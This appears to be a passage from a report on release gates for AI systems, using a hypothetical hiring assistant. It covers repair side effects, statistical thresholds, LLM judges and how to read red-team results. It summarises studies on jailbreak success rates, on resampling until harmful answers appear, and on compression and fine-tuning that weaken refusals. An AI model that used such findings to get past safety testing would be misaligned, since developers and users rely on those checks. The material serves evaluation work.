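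Part of the cause may be that the same parts of a model influence several kinds of behaviour. In seven selected cases, Meng and colleagues found between 30 and 185 neurons (small computing units) whose increased activity lowered one risk and raised another. They repeated five of the repairs with the weights of such neurons frozen. The repairs still met their original targets, and freezing the weights undid between 35% and 196% of the unwanted increase in the other risk. A figure above 100% means that risk ended up lower than before the repair. This is encouraging, but five hand-picked cases don't show that the method would work in general.

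### A safety repair that increased bias

One published model shows how a developer could easily miss a side effect of a repair. Its makers applied Safe Unlearning, which trains a model to forget harmful answers, to Mistral-7B-Instruct. On one fairness test, which asks whether the model agrees with stereotyped sentences, the original agreed with 19.1% of them and the repaired version with 48.8%, a relative increase of 155.5%.

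Another fairness test asks leading questions about the traits of social groups and counts how many the model fails to refuse. Both versions refused every question, so a developer whose fairness gate used only this test would see two perfect scores of zero. The test probably missed the change because a model can keep refusing leading questions while becoming more willing to endorse stereotypes. Privacy tests of the same model showed a similar pattern. Both versions refused all direct requests for private information, but the success rate of an attack that extracts email addresses from the model's training data rose from 33.8% to 54.1%.

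The method doesn't always have this effect. When Meng and colleagues applied Safe Unlearning to their own three models, agreement with stereotypes fell in every one, by 17% to 60%. A developer therefore can't rely on someone else's results with the same method and has to test its own repaired model.

### Which repairs cause the most trouble

The 18 controlled repairs suggest that safety repairs usually improve fairness. Safety repairs reduced fairness risk in eight comparisons and raised it in only two. Both increases were small and affected how well a Gemma model recognised stereotypes. All six safety repairs improved results on the only fairness test that measured agreement with stereotypes and had starting scores that were not close to zero.

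Fairness repairs had more mixed effects on safety, raising risk in eight comparisons and reducing it in six. The safety category includes over-refusal, and at least two of the eight increases were cases where the model refused more harmless requests. On harmful requests alone, three of the six fairness repairs made the model more compliant and three made it less so, but the largest increase was 56% and the largest decrease was about 6%. Fairness repairs harmed privacy most consistently, raising privacy risk in 14 of 17 comparisons and reducing it in two.

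These counts come from small models, and large commercial ones may react differently. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding safety instructions to a prompt could make older models such as LLaMA2-7B more biased and less truthful, while newer or larger models appeared more robust. This gives some reason to expect milder side effects in current models. CrossRiskEval also left out filters outside the model, so its results don't show what happens when a developer repairs a failure by adding one.

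Relative changes are also a poor guide to whether a model passes a gate. A 150% increase, from 0.2% to 0.5%, would still pass a 1% limit, while a 10% increase could push a borderline score over it. The significance tests account only for the randomness in how a model writes its answers. The Mistral scores were identical to three decimal places across the five runs, so that randomness certainly did not cause the change on those questions. But the runs don't show whether other questions would give the same result, or whether the repair would have the same side effect if someone trained the model again.

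### Repairs applied one after another

A developer who fails two gates may need two repairs, and the second can undo the first. To measure this, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, used six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and six repair methods, two each for safety, privacy and fairness. They tried every ordered pair of repairs from different categories, which made 144 combinations. Let M0 be the original model, M1 the model after the first repair and M2 the model after both. If S is the risk that the first repair was meant to lower, then:

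regression rate = [S(M2) − S(M1)] ÷ [S(M0) − S(M1)]

A rate of 0 means the second repair left the first repair's gain intact, and a rate of 1 means it erased that gain. A negative rate means the second repair reduced the first risk further.

In 57 of the 144 combinations, the second repair lowered the risk it targeted but raised the risk the first repair had targeted. Of the 48 combinations that began with each type of repair, this happened in 30 for fairness, 18 for safety and nine for privacy. These counts include even slight increases. The second repair undid less than 5% of the earlier gain in 19 of the 57 combinations and more than half of it in ten.

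In seven of those ten cases, continuous adversarial training (CAT) followed a fairness repair. CAT is a safety method that adds small disturbances to the model's internal representation of a harmful prompt and trains the model to stay safe despite them. It reversed between 19% and 72% of the fairness gain in each of the 12 combinations where the researchers applied it after a fairness repair.

The worst of these occurred in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after Unbias, a fairness method that trains a model to unlearn stereotyped associations. The table gives the results for both orders. A stereotype score of 0 means the model has no preference between stereotyped sentences and their opposites, and 1 means it always prefers the same kind.

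| Version of the model | Attack success rate | Stereotype score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.5% | 0.342 |
| Unbias only | 67.9% | 0.093 |
| Unbias, then CAT | 33.8% | 0.273 |
| CAT, then Unbias | 22.8% | 0.098 |

The finished model was better on both counts when CAT came first. Across the six models, this order always gave the lower stereotype score, and on four of them it also gave the lower attack success rate. That may partly be because Unbias came last and the researchers had trained it on examples from StereoSet, the same collection they used for the fairness test.

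The regression rate can also make the worse order of repairs look better. On the smallest Llama model, a safety repair called DPO lowered the attack success rate from 65.4% to 46.7%. A privacy repair called RMU then raised it to 52.5%, a regression rate of 0.31. In the opposite order, DPO did not harm the privacy repair, and the regression rate was −0.058. But the finished model's attack success rate was 55.5%, higher than in the first order. If the limit were 54%, only the first order would pass. A gate therefore has to be based on the finished model's scores rather than on how much each repair preserved.

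Meng and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of the conflicts might not recur if the training were repeated. They also tested a remedy that penalises the second repair for pushing the model's internal activity against the direction of the first. In six selected conflicts, it removed the regression and kept at least about 97% of the second repair's benefit.

CrossRiskEval found that safety repairs usually help fairness, but it did not test CAT, so CAT's damage to fairness does not necessarily contradict that finding. DPO, which appears in both studies, reversed some of an earlier fairness gain in only five of 12 combinations. Knowing that a change is a safety repair is not enough to predict its effect on the fairness score.

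### Making a model smaller

Developers also change models for reasons unrelated to a failed gate, such as cutting running costs. A smaller model needs less memory and answers faster. One way to shrink a model is low-rank factorisation, which replaces each large grid of weights with the product of two thinner ones. A grid with n rows and m columns has n × m numbers, while the two replacements have r × (n + m) in total, where r is a size the developer chooses. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 and an r of 512, the total falls from about 16.8 million numbers to 4.2 million.

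*Decomposed Trust* (Asante, Chowdhury and Li, 2025) applies three such methods to the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 base model. Each method breaks every grid into components, ranks them by contribution, and discards the weakest. The table compares the original model with the three versions that kept half of the total contribution.

| Measure | Original | Compressed versions |
|---|---|---|
| Email details from the training data that the model reproduced | 1.9% | 0.02–0.35% |
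| Personal data from a conversation that it revealed when asked | 5.7% | 42–57% |
| Accuracy lost under attack, judging whether two questions match | 37.5 points | 10–14 points |
| Accuracy lost under attack, judging whether one sentence follows from another | 6.8 points | from a gain of 3 to a loss of 23 |
| Correct moral judgements, without worked examples | 52.9% | 13–14% |
| Equalised-odds gap when predicting income | 0.05 points | 0.07–16.7 points |

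(The paper's own compression table lists 3.99% instead of 1.9% for the first measure, but that figure matches a version of the model trained on maths. Leakage fell a lot either way.)

A privacy test based on training data would have shown a clear improvement, while one based on conversations would have shown a severe loss of privacy. The two fairness measures also gave different results. In one compressed version, the equalised-odds gap rose to 16.7 points, but a fairness gate based on selection rates would have passed it because the difference in those rates only rose from 0.01 to 0.02 points.

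Asante and colleagues offer an explanation for the lost refusals. Earlier research found that a model refuses when its internal activity moves in a particular direction. Write this refusal signal as a sum of components with strengths λ₁, λ₂ and so on up to λᵣ. If compression keeps only the first k components, the squared size of the missing part is:

λ²ₖ₊₁ + λ²ₖ₊₂ + … + λ²ᵣ

This sum never shrinks as the developer discards more components. The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show how much of the signal is in the discarded part. The explanation also doesn't fit this experiment well, because a base model has not had the later training that teaches chat models to refuse.

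Some of the scores also need careful interpretation. The original model's moral judgements were barely better than chance, and its near-zero fairness gap is what one would expect from a model that predicts the same income for almost everyone. Accuracy lost under attack is measured from a model's ordinary accuracy, so a model that already gets the ordinary questions wrong can look robust because it has little accuracy to lose. These are good reasons not to treat the numbers as typical of compression, but they don't justify testing the full-size model and releasing the small one.

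Ordinary training for a new skill can be just as disruptive. When Asante and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter chat version of LLaMA-2 on maths, the share of immoral actions that the model labelled "not wrong" under jailbreak instructions rose from 38.3% to 90.1%.

### Rerunning every suite

Given these results, the safest procedure is for the developer to finish the candidate, including any compression, freeze it, and run every suite on that exact version. If the developer then changes the weights, prompts, filters or compression, they run every suite again. Verdicts from the old version can help them decide what to look for, but can't count towards release.

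Freezing has to cover more than the weights. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) treats turning a model's step-by-step "thinking" on or off as a change that can affect its safety, even though the weights stay the same. For systems that act over many steps, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds stored memories, workflows and the rules for using outside tools. Parts that were tested separately need a new test when the developer combines them. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that merging several adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust a model for a task, can invalidate the assumptions behind each adapter's test.

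Requiring a repaired model to pass every gate again takes less testing than it sounds. One failure is enough to block release, so the developer can start with the suite the repair is most likely to have made it fail, and skip the rest if it does fail. The developer needs to run every suite only if the model keeps passing.

But the process may never end. A fairness repair might break security, and the security repair might then undo the fairness gain, as CAT did. After a few such rounds, the developer would do better to train for both goals together or try the repairs in another order. Each new attempt also gives a borderline candidate another chance to pass by luck.

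### When a partial rerun is enough

Some changes can't affect a score. If a developer changes how the hiring assistant stores its logs, and the model's input and output text stays identical, there is nothing new to test. The developer should check that the text is identical, for example by replaying old requests with the same random seeds and comparing the answers.

The case for a partial rerun is stronger when a change can move a score in only one direction. Suppose the developer adds a filter that replaces some of the assistant's answers with a refusal and does nothing else. The filter can remove a harmful answer but can't create one, so the count of harmful completions on the same answers can't go up. The developer could reasonably keep the old pass on that measure. But over-refusal and fairness could both get worse. If the filter blocks answers that mention pregnancy, for instance, it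 will remove more women than men from the shortlist. The argument fails if the software asks the model to try again after a blocked answer, because the second answer is new.

Changes to weights and prompts rarely allow this kind of reasoning. The experiments above show how often a developer would be wrong to predict, for example, that a small adjustment for fairness won't affect security. If the developer runs only a few quick tests, the result can depend on which tests they choose, as it did with the repaired Mistral model. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) likewise found that conclusions about the effects of further training can change with the safety test and the grader that scores it.

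General quality scores can't replace separate safety, security and fairness gates. *SPQR* (2025) found that seemingly harmless further training often brought back harmful behaviour while quality scores held steady or improved. An overall average can also hide a change. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that removing safety examples from a model's training hardly changed the overall scores, because two opposite effects nearly cancelled out. On the safety-related questions alone, the model's faithfulness to its task rose by up to 7.5 percentage points.

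Partial reruns are still useful for rejecting candidates. A developer with ten possible repairs can try each on 100 paired applications and 50 attacks, and discard those that do badly. This avoids most of the testing without putting users at risk, since the worst outcome is discarding a good repair. The developer then runs the remaining repair through all three full suites, preferably with questions that weren't used to choose it.

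## Setting a threshold and deciding what evidence meets it

Once all three suites have run on the finished candidate, the developer has to decide whether the scores are good enough. Besides a limit such as "at most 1% harmful completions", the developer needs a rule for scores too close to the limit to be conclusive, because each score is measured on a sample and will differ somewhat from the true rate.

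### Three kinds of threshold

All three of the hiring assistant's gates use an absolute limit, which is a fixed number that applies to every candidate. A candidate can be much worse than the version already in use and still pass if it stays within the limit. For example, if harmful completions rise from 0.2% to 0.9%, the new version still passes a 1% limit, although users will see more than four times as many of them.

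A relative limit allows a candidate to be worse than an earlier version by no more than a set margin. The release gate in *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) blocks a candidate if its accuracy drops by more than 0.05 on the held-out tests of any earlier release. *AGO AI Quality Gate* uses a default margin of 0.03. A relative limit is useful when nobody knows what absolute level to expect, but a bad candidate can pass because the old version was bad too.

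Small permitted losses also add up. Suppose the hiring assistant's selection-rate ratio starts at 0.90, and the gate allows each release to score up to 0.03 below the previous one. The next four releases could score 0.87, 0.84, 0.81 and 0.78. All four pass, but the last is below the floor of 0.80. To prevent this, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, suggest comparing every release with one fixed reference version or keeping a running total of the permitted losses. Adding an absolute floor to the relative limit would also work.

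Under zero tolerance, a single failure blocks the release. *AGO AI Quality Gate* applies this rule to findings such as exposed personal data or a prompt injection, and the block holds even if someone has mistakenly set that test to report-only. How strict the rule is depends on the number of tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model that fails on 0.1% of prompts has a 59.4% chance of passing 520 prompts and a 0.7% chance of passing 5,000. A developer who tests less is therefore more likely to pass. The hiring assistant, with two harmful completions in 1,000 requests, would fail a zero-tolerance safety gate, but it might well have passed with 100 requests.

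The developer also needs a rule for missing results, whatever the threshold. *The Frontier Must Grow* counts an unmeasured check as a failure. *AGO AI Quality Gate* treats a malformed grade as an error for a person to review and never converts it into a score, because a zero caused by a software fault looks the same as a terrible result.

### How far a score can be from the true rate

Suppose a candidate's true failure rate is p, and the tests are independent of each other. The chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that chance to 5%:

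(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, if a model has no failures in 300 trials, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 1%, so the true rate could still be close to 1 in 100. By the exact formula, it takes 299 tests without a failure to rule out a rate of 1%. Kaur's figures for rarer failures are about 3,000 tests for a rate of 0.1% and 30,000 for 0.01%. For very rare and very serious harms, a large enough test soon becomes impractical, and Kaur argues that developers should then rely on other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

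The same method works when there are some failures. The upper limit is the failure rate at which a result this good or better would happen only 5% of the time. For the hiring assistant, the upper limit is about 0.63% for harmful completions (2 in 1,000 requests) and about 2.1% for successful attacks (5 in 500). Both are below the gates' thresholds of 1% and 3%, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain these two passes.

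That calculation assumes that the 500 attacks are independent, but testers often write a few templates and generate many variations of each. If one variation fails, the others probably will too, so they add less information than new attacks would. Kaur uses a standard correction:

effective sample size = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the number of variations per template, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. If the 500 attacks were 25 variations on each of 20 templates, and ρ were 0.1, they would provide about as much information as 147 independent attacks. The upper limit would rise from 2.1% to roughly 3.7%, which is above the 3% threshold. This is an approximation, but it shows that the number of attacks alone is not enough to judge a security result.

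The developer also has to say what it is counting. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that the model gave an answer worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of bad answers, so readers can't calculate the rate per answer, which is closer to what a user would experience.

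For the fairness ratio, the usual method is to work with logarithms. If the assistant shortlists x₁ men's applications at a rate of p₁, and x₂ women's at a rate of p₂, then:

standard error of ln(ratio) = √[(1 − p₁) ÷ x₁ + (1 − p₂) ÷ x₂]

With 300 men's and 225 women's applications shortlisted, the standard error of the log ratio is √(0.7 ÷ 300 + 0.775 ÷ 225), or about 0.076. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of ln 0.75 and converting back from logs gives a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of about 0.65 to 0.87.

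This treats the men's and women's applications as separate samples. In fact they were two copies of the same 1,000 applications, so neither group could have had stronger applicants by chance. A formula for paired data uses only the pairs in which the two copies got different verdicts. Here those are the 90 that favoured the man and the 15 that favoured the woman:

standard error of ln(ratio) = √[(90 + 15) ÷ (300 × 225)] ≈ 0.039

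The interval narrows to between 0.69 and 0.81, about half its previous width. Zhang and colleagues recommend pairing for the same reason when a developer compares a new model with an old one. If both models answer the same questions, the difficulty of the questions largely cancels out.

### Who has to prove what

Both intervals for the hiring assistant's ratio include 0.80, so the test hasn't settled whether the true ratio meets the floor. (It leaves little doubt that the assistant favours men. The question is whether it does so by more than the gate allows.) The verdict therefore depends on the burden of proof, and the developer has three options:

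- Block only if there is proof that the candidate misses the threshold.
- Use the measured value and ignore sampling error.
- Pass only if there is proof that the candidate meets the threshold.

The table applies each rule to the hiring assistant's results. The last two rows are for the repaired version, which had a better fairness ratio but was easier to attack. "Proof" means the one-sided 95% limit meets the threshold. The ratios use the calculation for separate samples.

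| Result | Threshold | Block only on proof of failure | Use the measured value | Pass only on proof of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 harmful completions in 1,000 | at most 1% | pass | pass | pass |
| 5 successful attacks in 500 | at most 3% | pass | pass | pass |
| Ratio of 0.75 | at least 0.80 | pass | block | block |
| Repaired version: ratio of 0.86 | at least 0.80 | pass | pass | block |
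| Repaired version: 20 successful attacks in 500 | at most 3% | pass | block | block |

The first rule passes everything, including a measured attack success rate of 4% against a limit of 3%. It also gets easier to pass as the developer runs fewer tests, because a small sample rarely proves anything. The third rule instead gives a developer who wants to pass a reason to collect more data.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference between the first and third rules with an example. A new model's true score is 0.20 worse than the old model's, the gate allows a loss of 0.05, and the standard error is 0.10. A gate that blocks only on proof of harm releases this model about 56% of the time, while a gate that requires proof of safety releases it less than 0.1% of the time. By the same arithmetic, a gate that uses the measured value would release it about 7% of the time.

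By default, the statistical check in *AGO AI Quality Gate* blocks a new version if the probability that it is worse than the old one by more than 0.03 is at least 80%, and sends it to a person if that probability is at least 50% but below 80%. In simulations of versions that had got worse, the "decision-grade" policy still released 22% to 35% of them, compared with 29% to 42% for a simple gate.

Requiring proof of success protects users best, but it is expensive. Suppose the hiring assistant's true ratio were 0.90, with 30% of men's applications shortlisted and 27% of women's. For separate samples, the number of applications that the developer needs in each group is:

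n = [(1 − p₁) ÷ p₁ + (1 − p₂) ÷ p₂] × [(1.645 + 0.842) ÷ ln(0.90 ÷ 0.80)]²

The 1.645 keeps the chance of a false clearance to 5%, and the 0.842 gives a good candidate an 80% chance of passing. The first bracket comes to about 5.04 and the second to about 21.1, so n is about 2,250 per group. With only 1,000 per group, this candidate would pass about half the time. With pairing, about 550 pairs would be enough if the two copies got different verdicts in one pair in ten.

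The number of applications needed rises steeply as the true ratio nears the threshold. If the ratio were 0.82, the developer would need about 55,000 applications per group, so a gate that requires proof will in practice block most candidates that only just meet the threshold. Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem in a small experiment on recognising handwritten digits. Their proposed updates were slightly more accurate on average than the old model, but the gate rejected all of them because there were only 35 to 37 test images for each digit. The developer can respond by collecting more data, improving the candidate until it is well above the threshold, or keeping the old version.

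### Comparing many groups

The hiring assistant's test compares only two groups. With ten groups there are 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 pairs, and noise will make some look unfair. Suppose the assistant shortlists all ten groups at a true rate of 30%, and the developer tests 100 applications from each. The lowest measured rate will typically be around 23% and the highest around 37%, a ratio of about 0.62. A gate that used the measured value would usually block this system, even though its true rates are equal. With 1,000 applications per group, the typical ratio would be about 0.86, which passes.

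Checking each pair for proof of unfairness doesn't solve this by itself. If each of 45 checks had a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the checks were independent, a fair system would fail at least one of them about 90% of the time. The true figure would be different, because each group appears in nine pairs and so the checks are not independent. The usual correction is to divide the 5% by the number of checks, but blocking a system then requires stronger proof, so the gate also lets more unfair systems through.

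Zhang and colleagues measured that effect in a simulation with up to 32 "slices", subsets of the test cases such as one language or one group of customers. The new model was worse than the old one by more than the gate allowed on only one slice, where the loss was 0.022 and the limit was 0.02. The table shows how often each rule released the new model with 512 test cases per slice.

| Rule | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
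|---|---|---|---|
| Block only on proof of harm, corrected for the number of slices | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Use the measured value | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| Pass only on proof of safety for every slice | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The 99.7% is less alarming than it looks, because this model only just broke the limit, and releasing it would do little more harm than releasing one that only just met it. The more useful finding is that checking more slices weakened the first rule and left the third about as strong as before.

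The third rule needs no correction for multiple comparisons because the candidate must pass every one. A candidate that is unfair to one group has at most a 5% chance of passing that group's comparison, however many others there are. But each added comparison gives a fair candidate another chance to fail. If it has an 80% chance of passing each of nine independent comparisons, it has only a 13% chance of passing them all. A developer who wants to check many groups therefore needs more data for each one, and data is often hardest to find for the smallest groups.

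### Testing until something passes

A 5% chance of false clearance applies to one attempt. If a candidate that just misses the threshold gets three independent tries, the chance that it passes at least once is:

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

This applies to a gate that requires proof of success. If the gate instead uses the measured value, a candidate right at the threshold passes about half the time, so three tries give it about an 88% chance of passing at least once. An honest developer might rerun a suite after a software fault, or make a small repair that has no real effect and test again.

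The problem gets worse when a developer tests many candidates and releases any that passes. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly too harmful, using a test that gave each at most a 5% chance of being wrongly cleared. At least one passed in 97.5% of the trials. Real candidates are usually variations on the same model, so their results would be more alike than in this simulation, and testing many of them would probably increase the risk of a false clearance by less.

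There are several ways to keep the overall chance at 5%:

- Choose one candidate using separate development data, and test only that one at the gate.
- Divide the 5% among the candidates. With 100 candidates, each must pass at the 0.05% level. In the simulation, this cut harmful releases to 3.0%.
- Fix an order beforehand, test each candidate at the full 5%, and stop at the first failure. The developer can then release any candidate that passed before that point.

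After a failed gate, Zhang and colleagues keep the old model in use and treat any repair as a new attempt. They require new test data for that attempt unless the developer planned for repeated testing from the start. Even with new data, more attempts mean more chances to pass by luck, so a developer who expects several attempts should also divide the 5% among them.

### When a language model does the grading

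The calculations so far assume that someone has graded every answer correctly. In large suites, the grader is often another language model, which developers call a judge. It can miss harmful answers, and it can flag harmless ones. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out how the two errors affect the score:

measured rate = catch rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

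The catch rate is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless answers that it flags. Suppose 1% of attacks on the hiring assistant really succeed, and the judge has a catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. The measured success rate is then about 2.9%, with 0.9% from real successes and 1.98% from false alarms. The false alarms bring a fairly secure candidate almost to the 3% limit.

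Missed harmful answers make the measured success rate too low. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared automated judges with people's verdicts on 596 answers. Three general-purpose language models caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful ones. If 5% of attacks on the hiring assistant succeeded, the measured rate could be between 0.3% and about 3.3%, depending on the judge, even with no false alarms. A specialised classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless.

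Judges may do even worse on answers to jailbreaks, which a security gate uses them to grade. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audits four specialised judges against more than 6,000 human labels, on answers from four open models under several kinds of attack. The judges were often little better than chance. However, people labelled only answers that a separate automated judge had first flagged as harmful. This left out plain refusals, which are easy to grade, so the four judges would score better on a normal mix of answers. The audit also can't show how many harmful answers the separate judge missed.

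The wording of the judge's instructions also affects its verdicts. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave judges the same records of AI agents' actions but changed the safety policy. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of the verdicts, almost always in the expected direction. But rewording a policy without changing its meaning also changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the changes seen when the researchers reran the same prompt. A larger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no such excess, so a better model may solve this problem.

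If a developer knows how often the judge makes each kind of error, they can correct the score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard formula that rearranges the one above:

corrected rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this is (2.88 − 2) ÷ (90 − 2), or 1%, the true rate. But the developer has to estimate both error rates from answers that people have labelled, and when failures are rare, a small error in those estimates can change the result a lot. If the true false-alarm rate were 2.5% instead of 2%, the corrected rate would be about 0.4%. In one example from Lee and colleagues, with a fairly poor judge, it took about 200 labelled answers to get an interval less than 10 percentage points wide, which is still far too wide for a gate with a 3% limit. *Bias and Uncertainty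 in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that such corrections can become unstable when the labelled set is small.

When failures are rare, it may be easier for people to read every answer the judge flags. With 500 attacks and a measured rate of 2.9%, that is about 15 answers. This removes the false alarms but doesn't find the failures the judge missed, so people also need to check a random sample of the answers it passed.

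Relative limits can also mislead because a judge's errors may differ between the old model and the new one. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the answers from each. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two, so their measured attack success rates are 46% and 60%. A developer might block a new version merely because it words its refusals in a way that leads the judge to misclassify them.

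*AGO AI Quality Gate* lets a judge's score block a release only after the developer has checked the judge against human labels for that use, with at least 100 cases for a serious decision. Until then, the score can only send a case to human review. Tests on a public collection of answers support this rule. They measured how well each judge ranked answers that stuck to their source documents above answers that did not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.603, although its output was always in the right format. GPT-4o scored 0.783 overall, but ranged from 0.62 to 0.88 depending on the subject. Both are older models, so current judges may well do better.

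A good result for a judge also doesn't automatically carry over to a new candidate model. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) derives mathematical upper limits on a judge's error rate, but these hold only while the model under test, its settings, its instructions and the mix of prompts all stay the same. The hiring assistant's fairness gate avoids this problem because a script can count who is on the shortlist without a judge.

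### Why red-team findings don't give a failure rate

Suppose a red team tries 200 attacks on the hiring assistant and three of them work. This result doesn't justify reporting a failure rate of 1.5% and applying the formulas above, because those formulas need a random sample from a defined set of attacks. Red-teamers drop approaches that fail and develop the ones that nearly work, so their attacks aren't a random sample.

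Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an attack success rate measures something only if the testers first define what attackers are trying to do, what counts as success, and what tools and information the attackers have. Without these definitions, red-teaming is an "existence proof" that a failure is possible, which can be reason enough to stop a release, but it doesn't show how often the failure will happen.

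A red team's success rate also depends on how many times it tries each prompt, perhaps as much as on the model's weakness. If a prompt has a 1% chance of working each time, the chance that it works at least once in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent an older model, Llama 2 7B, 160 supposedly harmful requests 50 times each, using no jailbreak but a setting that makes answers more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged a success. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on that model, though with a different judge.

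A red team's failure to find anything is equally hard to interpret. The rule of three doesn't apply, because each attack depends on the results of the previous ones. Kaur counts a whole campaign as a single trial, even if it includes 100 attempts. How much the result shows depends on how often the same team would break an unsafe model and how often it would break an acceptable one. If it would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, finding nothing reduces the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine, but if it would break 90% and 85%, the odds fall by only a third. These percentages are made up, and real ones are hard to get. A developer can estimate the team's success rate against unsafe models by having it attack a model with a known weakness, but Kaur writes that developers almost never report the result of such a check.

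A gate can still use what red-teamers find. The developer could decide beforehand that a single finding of certain kinds, such as a repeatable way to extract another applicant's personal data, will block the release.

### Who sets the threshold, and when

Statistics can show how much evidence a threshold requires, but someone still has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. Under Kaur's formula, if releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the developer should release the model only if the odds that it is unsafe are no higher than 1 to L.

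Suppose L is 100 and, before testing, the model is as likely to be unsafe as acceptable. A test with no failures must then reduce the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of 100. This takes 915 prompts if "unsafe" means a failure rate of 1% and "acceptable" means 0.5%, and 9,204 prompts if the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%.

The developer and the public may not agree on L. A delay costs the developer money, while unfair shortlists mostly harm applicants, who have no say in the release. A developer who sets the threshold and the burden of proof alone therefore has a reason to make both lenient. A regulator could set them instead, as it might in the audits that Biswas and colleagues describe. For a hiring product, employers or groups representing applicants could also take part.

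The developer has to set the threshold before seeing the results. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the developer also decide the groups, the scoring and the permitted chance of error before the final test.

The statistical method belongs on that list too. For the hiring assistant's ratio of 0.75, the paired formula used above gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of 0.8003. Another standard method, which tests whether the number of women's applications shortlisted is less than 0.8 times the number of men's, gives 0.7993. If the gate blocks release only when the ratio is shown to be below 0.80, the assistant passes under the first method and fails under the second. A developer who chooses the method after the test could therefore decide the result.

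## Combining the verdicts into one release decision

A developer who has a score and a threshold for each suite still needs a rule that turns several results into one decision. The all-must-pass rule releases a candidate only if it passes every blocking gate. The averaging rule releases it if a weighted mean of its scores is high enough. If sᵢ is the candidate's score on suite i, with higher scores better, the two rules are:

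all-must-pass: release only if sᵢ ≥ tᵢ for every i

averaging: release if w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ ≥ b

Here tᵢ is the threshold for suite i, wᵢ is its weight, the weights add up to 1, and b is the bar for the mean.

Suppose a candidate scores 0.98 for safety, 0.97 for security and 0.75 for fairness. With equal weights the mean is 0.90, which clears a bar of 0.85, but a fairness floor of 0.80 blocks the release. The fairness score could drop to 0.60 before the mean fell below the bar. Averaging can also be stricter. A candidate that scored 0.82 on all three would pass floors of 0.80 but miss the 0.85 bar.

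### Vetoes and averages

In educational testing, a rule that requires a pass on every test is called "conjunctive", and one that averages the scores is called "compensatory". A learner driver who has to pass both a theory test and a road test faces a conjunctive rule, because a perfect theory score doesn't make up for failing the road test. A school that averages a pupil's exam marks uses a compensatory rule.

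The compensatory rule has two advantages. Averaging reduces noise. If three scores each have a standard error of 0.03 and their errors are independent, the mean has a standard error of about 0.017. The rule also avoids rejecting an excellent candidate over one narrow miss, which is reasonable when a strength in one subject can replace a weakness in another.

That last condition is hard to meet here. With equal weights, a gain of 0.03 on safety offsets a loss of 0.03 on fairness, but the women whom the hiring assistant overlooks don't benefit from its better refusals. The weights determine how much reducing harm to some people can make up for increasing harm to others, and the developer has to defend them. The case for a conjunctive rule is strongest where nobody can defend the weights.

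A developer could try keeping the averaging rule and raising the bar. *One Gate Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on controls for AI agents, shows when this works. The paper adds up the gates' scores. Suppose three gates each give a score from 0 to 1, where 0 means "stop". With a bar of 2.5, any single 0 blocks the action, because the other two gates can contribute at most 2. With a bar of 2, an action can pass despite a single 0.

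Enforcing a minimum score above zero requires a higher threshold for the mean. To block every candidate with a fairness score below 0.80, even one with perfect safety and security scores, a developer would have to require a mean of at least (1 + 1 + 0.80) ÷ 3, or about 0.93. A candidate that scored 0.92 on all three would then fail, even if the developer considered 0.92 good enough for each.

Many published systems mix the two rules. *LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) computes a weighted score from six measures, including task success, policy compliance, cost and speed. Under the weights for a team that cares most about speed, policy compliance counts for 0.15, so a build that broke the policy every time but did perfectly on everything else would score 0.85. To stop such a build from being released, the harness also makes policy compliance a blocking gate. When Maiorano removed key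 safety instructions from two ticket-handling assistants, their policy pass rates fell by 93 and 97 percentage points, and the gate blocked both.

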